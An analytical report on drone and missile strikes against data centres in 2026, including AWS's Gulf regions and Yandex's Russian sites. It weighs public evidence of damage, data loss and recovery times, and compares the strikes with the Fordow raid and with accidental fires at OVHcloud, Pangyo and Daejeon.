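Customers who kept their backups in the same region could lose access to a disk and its backup within a day. A virtual machine's disk sits in a single zone, and customers can save copies of it, called snapshots, in the region's shared storage. On Sunday AWS told customers to restore from these snapshots, but the shared storage was returning errors once the second zone had failed.

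Copying also takes time. For example, a company with 100 terabytes of data and a one-gigabit-per-second connection would need a little over nine days to copy everything. In the 17 hours between the two failures in the Emirates, it could have copied less than 8 terabytes, or about 76 with a connection ten times as fast. Customers in Bahrain had at least 30 days between the first failure and the second, enough to copy all 100 terabytes three times on the slower connection. AWS also gave them instructions and a ready-made script for copying their files abroad.

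This difference probably saved a lot of data. AWS says that most customers in Bahrain had moved before the region became unavailable, and Amazon said a large number were already operating from other parts of the world. The company hasn't published a number for "most". Its statement also describes customers rather than data, and large firms with good technical staff are more likely to have moved than small ones.

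Legal limits may have kept some customers from moving their systems abroad. The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that Gulf customers now ask about a "digital embassy", which would let a government or company move its systems to another country in an emergency and keep them under its own control. Cormac Watters, an executive at the American software company Oracle, said this was already technically possible, but banks and some others would need their regulators' approval. That approval may come too late if they apply only after an attack.

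### Claude's outage on the same day

Anthropic's Claude failed around the world on 2 March, and some commentators blamed the drones. Improve the News (2026) attributed the failure to the fire at Amazon's site in the Middle East. If that were right, a strike on one Gulf country could interrupt a service used on every continent, and the attack would look far more effective.

The evidence is against this explanation. Ruohang Feng, who founded a database software project, called it "probably wrong" in *Claude's Global Outage*. He noted that the trouble mainly affected Claude's website, logins and user sessions, while the interface that other companies' programs use to reach the same models stayed largely available. Losing the computers that run the models should have disrupted both. The other explanation in his title is a "success tax", meaning the strain of too many new users at once.

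AWS's own log also offers little evidence of a worldwide failure. It lists five of the company's global services as affected, including the one that directs internet traffic to the right address. Most of these have a lower severity rating than the services inside the Gulf regions, and one fault AWS described was a delay in passing address changes to its equipment in and around Bahrain. Red Hat, Aiven and MongoDB likewise reported problems with services they ran in the Gulf. None of this rules out a hidden dependence on the damaged sites, but the only evidence for the claim about Claude is that the dates coincide.

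### How the outlook worsened

AWS's estimates began at a few hours. The table gives the main ones by date, in UAE time.

| Date | Emirates | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, evening | Recovery "multiple hours away" | No damage reported |
| 2 March, before dawn | No estimate for restoring power | No damage reported |
| 2 March, evening | At least a day | At least a day |
| 3 March, before dawn | "Prolonged" | "Prolonged" |
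| 30 April | Several months; region unreliable | Several months; region unavailable |
| 15 September | Data held only in one zone beyond recovery; more news in "the coming months" | Data held only in the region beyond recovery; more news in early 2027 |

AWS's estimate of "at least a day" was a minimum, so it was never strictly wrong, but a customer could easily have read it as a forecast and waited. The estimate was weak because AWS gave it before anyone had fully assessed the damage. On 3 March teams were still examining the buildings, and AWS had already begun to warn that recovery would be slow.

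In its April notices, AWS said for the first time that repairs would take months. It also suspended the relevant charges in both regions, so it may have expected to sell nothing there for some time. Some press accounts later treated the April estimate as a promise of repair within six months, though AWS never gave a number. Centrum.cz traces the figure to the American technology site Ars Technica, which had added the two months already gone to the "several" still to come.

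The war interrupted repairs in Bahrain between March and April. Centrum.cz mentions renewed drone activity around the region on 24 March and a report of a fire at an Amazon-linked site on 1 April. That fire may have disabled the second zone; AWS dates the loss only to April. Goldman dates the attack to 30 April, the day AWS published its notice, so he may have taken the date from there. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also made heavy electrical and cooling equipment slower and more expensive to import.

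On 21 July Iran claimed another attack on the Bahrain site, and Amazon declined to comment. This is probably the cruise-missile strike described in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, after which Iranian state media called the site "destroyed". ABNA's *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu* reports an Iranian agency's claim that satellite images confirm the attack, but that would not prove the site was destroyed. The attack interrupted no services because the region had been unavailable since April, but it may have destroyed disks that engineers still hoped to read.

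By 15 September AWS had "exhausted every option" in Bahrain and couldn't restore any data held only in that region. In the Emirates it had given up on data that customers had kept only in the first zone to fail, but it was still trying to recover data from the other two zones and the region's shared storage. AWS listed the third zone as affected in its September notice without explaining why, though that zone had been working normally in March. The cause may have been its links to the other two zones or some later damage.

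In its notices, AWS attributed the damage in Bahrain to the failures of March and April and didn't mention the July strike. It reached a similar conclusion about one Emirati zone, where no July attack is known. The notices therefore don't support blaming the July strike for the final loss. More likely, the first estimates were too optimistic about equipment that had been exposed to an explosion, fire and water.

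Iranian media have made the September outage look worse than it was. ABNA relayed a calculation that more than 96 per cent of Amazon's services in the two regions were still out, because only five of over 130 in the Emirates and five of over 140 in Bahrain had returned. The five that AWS marked as restored are global services, such as traffic direction, which never depended wholly on the Gulf. The percentage also counts a product that works badly for some customers the same as one that has stopped. Some customers' systems in the Emirates were still running normally in April, but the percentage doesn't measure how many. For Bahrain, the Iranian account is close to accurate. In mid-November AWS's log still listed both regions as disrupted and contained nothing newer than the September notices.

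### What Iran gained

The strikes succeeded in interrupting services, for days for ordinary users and for months for customers who stayed. They disrupted payments, taxis and banking in a country that Iran wanted to hurt. Nobody can measure the total interruption without knowing how many users were affected and how many hours each service was down, but Careem's quick return suggests that it was short for well-prepared firms.

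Iran said it struck the sites because they supported American military activity, and its legal defence rests mainly on that claim. No effect on American operations has been shown. American forces kept hitting hundreds of targets a day throughout March, so any loss of computing in the Gulf didn't stop the campaign. A smaller effect, such as an analyst's program running slowly for a few hours, could have gone unreported, because the Pentagon has good reason not to disclose it. But Iran has published no evidence of one, and any military software in those regions could have moved abroad by the same routes as Careem.

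Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) describes the data loss as permanent, so customers who had no other copy will never get their files back. AWS hasn't disclosed how many customers were affected, how much they lost or what the files contained. Nothing suggests that Iran set out to destroy records. Destroying a small business's accounts would have given Iran no military benefit, and Iran couldn't have known in advance whose files would survive.

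The strikes also took a lot of computing capacity out of use. By mid-September the two damaged Emirati zones had been impaired for about six and a half months each, or 13 zone-months in total. If Bahrain had three zones, it lost one for March and all three from some point in April, which adds roughly 16 more. The combined figure of nearly 30 zone-months assumes that the zones were equal in size and fully out of use, which they may not have been. The net loss is smaller because customers rented replacement capacity in Europe and elsewhere. AWS's products for building and running AI models are among the disrupted services in both regions, but there is no report that either region housed a large training cluster or that anyone's model was delayed. AI programmes mainly lost places to run finished models close to Gulf users.

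Coercion is harder to judge, because companies seldom explain why they delay an investment. The best evidence that Iran changed some decisions concerns the five-gigawatt AI campus planned for Abu Dhabi. The Emirati government is considering spreading it over several sites around the country and may put parts of it underground, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Insurance has become much more expensive. Watters said that Oracle's Gulf customers were postponing routine purchases but going ahead with strategic ones, and that Oracle was reluctant to reveal where all its new data centres were.

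OpenAI's part in the campus is a weaker example. The company was expected to take a fifth of the capacity, or about one gigawatt, but in September it still hadn't signed a lease. ABNA claims that the whole project has stopped, although EnterpriseAM described it in October as under construction. The parties announced the plan in May 2025. About ten months then passed without a lease before the first drone hit, so the war can't have started the delay, though it may have prolonged it.

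Most of the investment in Gulf AI projects has stayed. EnterpriseAM reports that builders have continued work on more than $100 billion of large projects without a general stoppage. Oracle opened a couple of new data centres in the region in the six months to October and plans more in the next six. If Iran hoped to separate the Emirates from American technology, the opposite had happened four months later, when the American government moved closer to the Emirates on AI. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) describes a July rule that lets two Emirati companies buy advanced American chips without an export licence until April 2027. The rule also exempts eight American companies from licences for what they build in the Emirates.

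Investors may still be waiting to see whether the attacks resume. Tahir Gok, a consultant on Gulf data centres, told EnterpriseAM that at the start of the year he would have ranked the Middle East ahead of Europe for growth, but that he now prefers to wait. In late October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish governments and funds that give money, land or energy to AI companies helping Iran's enemies. He was demanding that the Gulf states end support they had continued to give for nearly eight months after the first strike.

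## Battle-damage assessment and the strikes on Yandex

Amazon's engineers could inspect their own buildings in the Gulf, but their first estimates of the repair time were far too short. An attacker has to judge such damage from outside, a task that armed forces call battle-damage assessment. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Journalists and computing specialists tried to assess the damage from public evidence, and some concluded that Russian AI had been set back by years.

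### Three levels of damage

American doctrine divides battle-damage assessment into three levels. Physical damage is how much of the building or equipment the attack broke. Analysts judge it mainly from images. The first report usually comes within hours and may rely on a single source. Functional damage is what the target can no longer do, and for how long. To estimate it, analysts need several kinds of evidence and some knowledge of how the target works. Target system assessment compares the effect on the wider system the target belongs to, such as an air-defence network, with what the commander wanted to achieve, and can take weeks.

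The Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026), the syllabus of a five-day course for American staffs, still teaches the method set out in the Joint Chiefs' instructions. Analysts are also supposed to label their findings possible, probable or confirmed, but politicians often omit these labels when they quote the findings.

For a bridge, the three levels usually match. If the span has collapsed, nothing can cross, and the analyst only has to find out whether there is another bridge nearby. Damage to a data centre is harder to assess. A fire can burn part of the roof while the servers below keep running, and a hall that looks intact from above may be full of machines ruined by water, smoke or heat. A building can also go offline because firefighters cut its power, as they did at Amazon's first Emirati site.

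The effect on the wider system depends on how much spare capacity the owner had. Suppose a company has six equal data centres, each running at two-thirds of capacity, so its work would fill four. An attack shuts two of them and half of a third. The company loses about 42 per cent of its capacity, but the remaining three and a half sites can still carry 87.5 per cent of its work. If the sites had been running at half capacity, they could have carried all of it. This assumes the company can move any job to any site, which is rarely true.

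### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | How soon | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Burnt or collapsed roofs, debris, later rebuilding | Hours to days, depending on orbits and cloud | Visible damage looks decisive, and hidden damage goes uncounted |
| Network traffic data | Whether a service responds and how much traffic it sends | Minutes | A server without power looks the same as a destroyed one |
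| Users' complaints | Which services people can't use | Minutes | Popular services attract the most reports, whatever the cause |
| Company notices | Which systems failed and what the owner has recovered | Minutes for outages, weeks for losses | The company wants to keep customers and limit its liability |
| Intercepted calls and messages | What people at the site, or their superiors, believe | Hours to days, but the public sees only leaks | Speakers may be guessing or covering up, and leakers choose what to release |

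Early accounts of the strike at Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, differed without contradicting each other. The regional governor said that air defences had shot down two drones and that a fire had broken out on the roof of a local business he didn't name. Images from the American satellite company Planet Labs showed roof damage and traces of fire at Yandex's data centre. Yandex Cloud, the division that rents out the company's computers, reported power problems in one availability zone from 1.31 am Moscow time, and the zone was still unavailable at 8.26. UA.News' *Satellite images have captured damage to Yandex's data center in Russia* reports all three accounts. Together, the images and the company's notice established physical damage and a loss of function, but not how many servers would work again once they had power.

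UNN's *Photos have emerged showing the aftermath of the strike* (2026) cites Mark Krutov, a journalist at Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, as saying that satellite images showed damage to at least half of the buildings at the data centre in Vladimir, east of Moscow. Yandex had already reported that the whole site was shut, so the functional damage was greater than the visible physical damage. The share of servers lost can't be worked out from Krutov's finding, because the damaged buildings might have held most of the machines or very few of them, and a building counts as damaged whether it has a small hole in the roof or has lost the roof entirely.

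Owners can also try to hide a site. The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026) reports that Yandex's map service blurred the satellite images of four of the company's data centres, though it isn't known when or why. The blurring does little to prevent damage assessment, because foreign satellite companies sell their own images. No intercepted call about the Yandex strikes is known to have leaked, so the only public evidence from people inside the buildings is what Yandex chose to publish.

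### Three sites in four days

Ukraine struck Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. Benson's *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (2026) reports that Kyiv called the attacks retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Yandex said it had halted all operations at Sasovo and later at Vladimir, and that the Kaluga strike had disabled part of the site. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) counts three of the company's six data centres as hit, while Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank’s data center for the first time* (2026) gives the company's total as five. Neither fraction measures lost capacity, because Kaluga, the largest site, lost only several modules.

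The outages spread beyond Yandex's customers. According to Meduza, people had trouble with the website of St Petersburg's Pulkovo airport, a restaurant chain's app and services that monitor the blood sugar of people with diabetes. Some users of Yandex's payment service couldn't reach their money, and people in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan couldn't order taxis. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) counted at least six affected countries. Two Russian government systems, for veterinary inspections and for tracing pesticides, also went into emergency mode, which the agency responsible attributed to a power cut in the Vladimir region. The strike may also have caused the power cut, but the timing of the failures doesn't prove that the two systems ran on Yandex's servers.

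By 12 October, sources in the IT market had told the Russian business daily Kommersant that replacing the lost equipment could take up to six months, according to Meduza's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drone strikes* (2026). These outsiders were estimating an upper limit the day after the last strike, when Yandex itself said it couldn't give a date. Other outlets then reported six months as the time needed to restore the data centres, which is a different claim because a building can be ready before its servers arrive, or the other way round.

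Customers got their services back much sooner, although the date depends on how recovery is defined. Yandex Cloud says it had restored its key services by 23 October, 15 days after the first strike. But Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* (2026) describes a letter telling customers that the effects of the attacks had lasted until 18 November, which would make the disruption 42 days long. Yandex had a commercial reason for using each date. The earlier one reassured the public, and the later one extended the period in which the company could plead circumstances beyond its control if it missed its service guarantees.

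Yandex's figures for recovered data need similar care because they cover two different products. For Yandex Disk, where people keep their photographs and documents, the company said it had restored access to 99.99 per cent of the data by 30 November and had not confirmed any case in which every copy of a file was lost. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reports that the service kept copies at different sites and that staff spent weeks reassembling racks of drives and then repairing damaged files. For Yandex Cloud, which companies use, Yandex recovered 97.16 per cent of the data and gave up on the rest.

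It is unclear what the 97.16 per cent is a percentage of. TechRadar describes it as a share of the data affected by the strikes, but the statement in Prime's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ более чем к 97% данных в Yandex Cloud* (2026) refers to customers' data in Yandex Cloud, which could mean all of it. If it does, and the damaged sites held, say, 40 per cent of the total, the 2.84 per cent lost would be about 7 per cent of the data at those sites.

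Yandex's statement is also the best public evidence of damage inside the buildings. The company blamed the permanent loss of customers' files on critical damage to equipment and on customers who had made no backups on its platform. The admission is credible because companies seldom volunteer such losses, and it means that the strikes destroyed at least some storage equipment, which satellite images could not have shown. The claim about backups deserves less weight because it shifts part of the blame to the customers.

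The boldest claims concerned Yandex's three supercomputers, Chervonenkis, Lyapunov and Galushkin, which it uses to train AI models. UNN's *After "Yandex" — "Sberbank* reports that Fire Point, a Ukrainian arms maker, said after the Vladimir strike that all three were unavailable. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), reprinted from the science news site T-invariant, cites four computing specialists who said they were convinced of serious damage. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports that Yandex replied on 26 October that all three had survived unharmed and that it had moved them.

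| Date | Claim | Who made it | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Roof fire at an unnamed business near Sasovo | Regional governor | Yandex confirmed that its data centre had shut down |
| 8 October | Main services working as usual | Yandex | Outages in mail, payments, taxis and file storage |
| 9 October | Several modules out of action at Kaluga | Yandex | Nobody has published a fuller count |
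| 11 October | Vladimir completely shut | Yandex | Images showed damage to at least half the buildings |
| 12 October | Three of six data centres hit | Meduza | Yandex confirmed the three; counts of the total vary |
| 12 October | Up to six months to replace equipment | Kommersant's market sources | Services returned sooner; the six months end in April 2027 |
| 12 October | Russian bot traffic at 49 per cent of normal | Cybersecurity experts | Cloudflare found that malicious bots had changed networks |
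| By 14 October | All three supercomputers unavailable | Fire Point | Yandex's later statement implied that they were offline |
| 15 October | Supercomputers badly damaged, AI set back by years | T-invariant and its specialists | Yandex denied any damage; nobody independent has inspected them |
| 26 October | Supercomputers unharmed and moved | Yandex | No independent confirmation |
| 10 November | 97.16 per cent of cloud customers' data recovered | Yandex | No outside audit |
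| 2 December | 99.99 per cent of data on Yandex Disk accessible | Yandex | No outside audit |

Yandex's early reports of which sites had stopped operating have proved largely accurate, but its reassurance about services turned out to be wrong. Nobody outside the company can yet check its claims about the supercomputers.

### The claim that Russian AI lost years

T-invariant's specialists inferred the state of the machines from the fires and from what they knew of Yandex's cooling. Smoke can reach rooms that the flames don't, and soot conducts electricity, so it can short-circuit the electronics it settles on. The specialists expected cleaning to take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips to take years because Russia struggles to import them. This is a sound account of what might have happened, but none of them is reported to have examined the equipment.

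The damage was described with more certainty as the story was repeated. Meduza's article said that the supercomputers had "likely suffered serious damage" and that replacing chips could take years. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), which cites the same investigation, says that soot entered the racks and caused widespread short circuits, and that replacement "will take years". Nothing in the UA.News article suggests that anyone had found new evidence since Meduza's report.

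Yandex's denial is also open to doubt. The company waited 18 days to comment on the machines. It had investors to reassure, and announcing that the supercomputers had been moved gave Ukraine a reason not to strike the old sites again. But it had promptly admitted that two data centres were completely shut, and it later admitted losing customers' data, so it does not deny all damage.

Yandex's denial is stronger evidence the less likely the company was to issue it if it were false. Suppose an outsider who has read the specialists puts the chance of serious damage to the supercomputers at 60 per cent. Suppose also that Yandex would certainly announce that they were unharmed if that were true, and would have a 40 per cent chance of saying so if it were false. After the announcement, the estimate falls to 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1), or 37.5 per cent. If Yandex would say they were unharmed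 whether or not it was true, the estimate stays at 60 per cent. These inputs are guesses, but on any reasonable choice the denial weakens the specialists' claim without disproving it.

Even undamaged machines do no work while they are being moved. Yandex said in late October that it was still installing its three supercomputers at new sites, and it isn't known to have announced since then that they are running. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) cites a source close to the company who told Forbes Russia that the three don't depend on one another, so Yandex can restart each as soon as it is ready. iXBT's *«Яндекс» спас свои суперкомпьютеры* (2026) gives their combined speed on a standard test as 50.36 petaflops (one petaflop is a million billion calculations a second), of which Chervonenkis provides 21.53. If Chervonenkis were out for two months and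 the other two for four, Yandex would lose about 158 petaflop-months, or a little over three months of work by all three.

The strikes would set Yandex back by years only if they ruined a large share of the chips and Yandex could neither replace them nor train its models elsewhere. The best-supported of these conditions is that Yandex would struggle to replace the chips. Newsbeast's *Ουκρανικά drones χτύπησαν το μεγαλύτερο data center της Ρωσίας* (2026), a Greek article drawing on Reuters, reports that Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, acknowledged on 29 September that his bank and Yandex both struggle to buy modern AI chips. But scarcity matters only if the chips are lost, and Yandex says they aren't.

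Yandex's three supercomputers all use a chip that Nvidia released in 2020, and Chervonenkis, which ranked 19th in the world in 2021, now ranks 101st. Losing them would reduce Yandex's computing power by far less than losing a new cluster of the same size. But a company that can't buy new chips may depend on its old ones for longer than a foreign rival would.

Russia's AI work also doesn't depend on Yandex alone. Sberbank has its own family of models, GigaChat, and a supercomputer in Moscow that none of the October strikes is reported to have hit. Sberbank estimates that it and Yandex are up to nine months behind the leading American and Chinese companies, but it has an interest in making the gap look small, and most outsiders would probably put it higher. Without an agreed estimate of the gap before the strikes, nobody can say how far they set Russia back relative to its rivals.

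The public evidence supports a delay of at least several weeks, and perhaps several months, in whatever Yandex was training on these machines, but it doesn't support a delay of years. A new run of the standard speed test would show that the machines work, but a new Yandex model would not, because the company might have trained it before the strikes or on rented equipment. If 2027 passes without any sign of the supercomputers, the specialists' view will be much more plausible than it is now.

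### Half the bots

The second popular claim was that the strikes had silenced Russia's bots, the automated accounts that spread propaganda on social media. By 14 October, Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, had said that the strikes had reduced the bots' activity. President Volodymyr Zelensky said there was "less hatred and provocations" online.

The only figure behind the claim that the bots fell silent comes from cybersecurity experts who, according to Meduza, found that Russian bot traffic had fallen to 49 per cent of its usual level. If that is right, about half of the traffic continued.

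The figure may reflect a loss of search-engine traffic rather than a fall in propaganda. In traffic data, a bot is any automated program, and search engines run very large ones, called crawlers, to read and index web pages. Cloudflare found that Yandex's search crawling stopped after the strikes. Suppose, for example, that the crawler normally accounted for 40 of every 100 units of Russian bot traffic. If it stopped and the total fell to 49, traffic from all other bots fell from 60 units to 49, or about 18 per cent. If the crawler had accounted for 51 units, traffic from the other bots wouldn't have fallen at all.

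Traffic is also a poor measure of propaganda. An account that posts a hundred insults a day sends very little data, while a crawler copying a news site sends many requests but posts no propaganda. A proper test would follow a fixed set of known propaganda accounts for several weeks before and after the strikes, and compare them with similar accounts run from elsewhere. Some of the people who run the accounts may well have lost their tools for a few days, as millions of other Russians did. Whether they had returned by November matters more, and nobody appears to have published an answer.

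### Kyiv and Balakovo

Russia's September strikes on Kyiv's data centres have left less public evidence, partly because Ukrainian wartime rules restrict what people may publish about attacks. The clearest case is Parkovyi, a convention centre with a data centre inside. Drones hit it twice on 23 September, according to EMPR's *Sberbank Data Center Attack Disrupts Services*, though RTVI, citing the Russian defence ministry, gives the date as 24 September. Photographs could show the heavy damage to the building within a day. The public learned that the loss of function was permanent or close to it about a week later, on 1 October, when the owner announced that it was closing the site completely because of critical damage to its equipment.

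Some Ukrainian television channels lost their signal after an attack on the telecoms company Cosmonova on 25 and 26 September. Russia's ministry justified its campaign by saying that the sites had military uses, and the loss of television channels neither supports nor undermines that claim. Russia has published no evidence that a Ukrainian headquarters lost information or that a unit was slower to act, which it would need to show that the strikes worked on its own terms. MiroHost kept most of its customers online after losing its Kyiv site, so destroying a building sometimes achieved very little.

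Ukraine's strike on Sberbank's data centre at Balakovo on 14 October raises a different difficulty, because accounts disagree about what was there beforehand. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* says the site was under construction and due for completion in early 2027, and that the strike appears from photographs to have damaged the building. Ukrainian analysts cited by EMPR say the first part was already operating and the rest was due by 2030. If the first part was running, the strike may have destroyed servers as well as walls and perhaps some months of building work.

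Sberbank confirmed the attack and said all its services were working normally, but users reported trouble with the bank's online services and with GigaChat, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones reportedly hit Sberbank data center in Russia*. Monitoring sites also recorded complaints that day about the social network VK, the online shop Ozon, another bank and Yandex, which was still recovering from its own outages. A fault shared by so many companies is more likely to lie in a network or supplier they all use than in one bank's unfinished building. The complaints show that something failed, but they are weak evidence that the Balakovo strike caused it.

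VK said its services stayed online after a drone hit its data centre on 18 October. Such a statement can be accurate and still leave out the damage, because a company has no obligation to tell the attacker what it lost.

### Fordow, June 2025

Governments with spy satellites and intercepted calls also disagree about damage. On 22 June 2025, American bombers attacked Iranian nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at a third site at Isfahan. Fordow was a uranium enrichment plant deep inside a mountain, where centrifuges increased the share of the isotope needed for reactors and bombs. Satellite images showed holes in the ridge above the plant, but not the halls that held the centrifuges.

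| Date (2025) | Who | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June, Washington time | President Trump | Sites "completely and totally obliterated" |
| 24 June | US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked early report | Programme set back by months |
| 25 June | Director of the CIA | Several key facilities would take years to rebuild |
| 25 June | Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | Ability to develop nuclear weapons set back by many years |
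| 28 June | Head of the International Atomic Energy Agency | Some enrichment could resume within months |
| 2 July | Pentagon spokesman | Programme set back by one to two years |

Trump announced the result on the night of the attack, before analysts could have completed even the physical assessment. When CNN and other outlets reported the Defense Intelligence Agency's early findings three days later, the White House called them "flat-out wrong". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, stressed that the agency had low confidence in them. That was true, but a low-confidence estimate of a months-long setback does not support Trump's claim of obliteration.

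Some of these assessments are compatible because they measure different things, though most headlines compared them as rival estimates. The CIA's director said that rebuilding the key facilities could take years, while the head of the international agency thought Iran could restart some centrifuges within months. Both could be right if Iran restarted a small number of centrifuges somewhere other than Fordow. Neither estimate measures how long Iran would need to build a bomb. That also depended on about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which inspectors could no longer locate with certainty, and on whether Iran's leaders decided to try.

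Secret evidence didn't settle the matter either. The Washington Post reported on 29 June that the United States had intercepted a conversation in which Iranian officials said the damage was less than they had expected. The White House replied that the Iranian officials couldn't know what had happened under hundreds of feet of rubble. The objection is fair, since any intercept shows only what the speakers believe, but it applies equally to American officials who claimed to know that nothing had survived.

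In August 2025 Hegseth dismissed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Officials cited a loss of confidence but did not publicly explain further, so it is unclear whether the leaked assessment was the reason. Analysts could easily conclude that it was, which gives them a reason to keep quiet the next time they doubt a president's account of a strike. It also remained unclear who had been right, because the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again eight months after the Fordow raid, before anyone could see how long Iran would have taken to recover if left alone.

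## Repair, replacement and relocation

After an attack on a data centre, restoring services, repairing the building and replacing the computing equipment take very different lengths of time. Users have mostly got their services back, from whatever location, within hours to weeks. Getting the building working again takes months if the damage is serious. Replacing lost equipment also takes months for ordinary servers, but can take years for advanced AI chips, especially in a country under sanctions.

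### What holds up each clock

Services return fastest where the owner paid for a backup site before the strike. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan by South Korea's presidential committee on AI, lists the recovery times that the country's public health insurer works to. A second site that runs the same software all the time takes over within a second. A fully equipped standby site needs three hours, and a partly equipped one needs two to four weeks. If it has only stored copies of its data, the insurer allows more than four weeks, presumably because it would first have to find machines to load them on.

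Running a second site in parallel allows the fastest recovery but is also the most expensive arrangement. The committee's plan budgets 212 billion won (roughly $150 million) to do this for 13 government systems, and 94 billion won to give 121 others a live copy of their data. That is about 16 billion won per system for the first group and less than 1 billion for the second, though the 13 systems are probably larger. South Korea's interior ministry told the committee that recovery can be almost instant if the second site is within 50 kilometres, since changes have to reach both sites and signals take longer to travel farther. At that distance, a fire at one site would not reach the other, but a single air raid could hit both.

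A data centre's owner can shorten the time customers are without service by helping them move elsewhere. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a monitoring company's copy of Amazon's notices, shows that in March Amazon gave priority to the tools customers needed to copy their data and software out of the damaged regions. The Insider reports that Yandex agreed with three rivals, VK Cloud, Selectel and K2Cloud, to speed up the transfer of its customers to them.

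Repairs begin with making the site safe. A fire broke out in South Korea's government data centre at Daejeon on the evening of 26 September 2025, and firefighters didn't fully put it out until 6 pm the next day. Staff had the cooling running on the lower floors by 5.30 am on 28 September and began restarting systems that evening, 26 hours after the fire was out. A server room on the same floor as the fire hadn't burned down, but cleaners didn't finish removing dust from it until 5 October, and staff didn't restore its power until 11 October.

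The repair then has to wait for parts. Manufacturers build most large electrical equipment to order, and the boom in AI data centres has lengthened the wait to a year or more for some items. In a war zone, shipping may be interrupted and contractors may refuse to come.

The owner must also decide whether to repair the site while another attack is possible. If the enemy has a 10 per cent chance of hitting the building again each month, the chance that it gets through its first year back in service without being hit is 0.9 to the power of 12, or about 28 per cent. Most owners would rather rent capacity elsewhere until the danger passes, and a ceasefire may not be enough to change their minds. One was in effect on 30 April, when Amazon said that repairs in the Emirates would take several months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026), but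 Iran claimed another attack on Amazon's Bahrain site in July.

How quickly an operator can replace servers depends on the market for servers and chips. After the October strikes, Russian market participants told Kommersant that a buyer could hardly obtain a significant volume of servers before the end of 2026. Kommersant's industry source expected Yandex to use several supply channels, including foreign ones. Rival cloud companies also wanted more servers, which the market participants expected to raise prices. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* quotes a specialist who pointed to a global backlog for chips and other components. Export controls add to that delay because Russian companies can't order the chips directly from the manufacturer.

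Purchasing rules can slow replacement even in a rich country with access to every supplier. South Korea's cabinet approved the main emergency budget for Daejeon 25 days after the fire. The budget was 152 billion won, including 130 billion for computing equipment and about 16 billion for the building. A member of the AI committee later warned that government agencies could hardly meet a five-day recovery target if they had to buy new servers through normal procurement.

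### Three accidental fires

Accidental data centre fires are a useful comparison because no attacker was claiming success and the site was not still under attack. The owners had reputations to protect, but they also had to answer to investigators and courts.

The fire at Strasbourg on 10 March 2021 destroyed one of four buildings belonging to OVHcloud, a French hosting company, and part of another. Firefighters cut the power to the whole site, so customers in the two undamaged buildings also went offline. OVHcloud first planned to restart the surviving buildings within five to nine days. On the ninth day, smoke from batteries in the partly burned building forced another shutdown. The company then gave up on that building and moved its usable servers elsewhere. OVHcloud builds its own servers, so it could make thousands of replacements within weeks, which Yandex could not.

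DW's *Data centers* (2026) notes that many customers had their backups in the same building as their original data. Some had paid for those backups, and in 2023 a French court ordered OVHcloud to compensate one customer whose backup had burned along with the original.

A battery fire on 15 October 2022 cut power to SK C&C's data centre at Pangyo, south of Seoul. Its biggest customer was Kakao, which runs South Korea's dominant messaging app and had about 32,000 servers there. Text messages worked again after about ten hours, but the science ministry found that Kakao needed 127.5 hours to restore everything. Kakao had copies of its data in other buildings, but it kept the tools for switching to its standby servers only at Pangyo.

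Naver, the country's largest search company, also had servers in the building and took between 20 minutes and 12 hours to restore its main services. The comparison is imperfect because Naver's main data centre is elsewhere, so it depended less on Pangyo. But the same fire affected both companies, so most of the difference in recovery time came from how each had arranged its systems beforehand. An attacker could not have predicted either company's recovery time from the damage to the building alone.

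The Daejeon fire started when workers were moving lithium-ion batteries from a server room to the basement and one caught fire. The Pangyo fire had prompted the move as a safety improvement. All the centre's systems stopped, but most were undamaged. Of the 647 systems officials first counted, the fire destroyed 96 and staff shut down the other 551 to protect them from the heat, according to BEST Magazine's *south korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. Officials later raised the total to 709.

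The first repair estimates after the South Korean data centre fire were too short, as Amazon's were in the Gulf. The interior ministry first estimated at least two weeks, and an official gave a longer schedule the next day. Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* reports that by the afternoon of 29 September staff had restored only 73 of the 647 systems, but 20 of the 36 most important ones. Repairs continued to favour the important systems, and by 24 October 85 per cent of the top-grade systems were running, compared with 62 per cent of the lowest grade, according to Asia Business Daily's *Restoration Rate of Government Network Systems Reaches 67.8%... 'Munseo24' Service Resumes*. The last systems came back on 30 December, 95 days after the fire.

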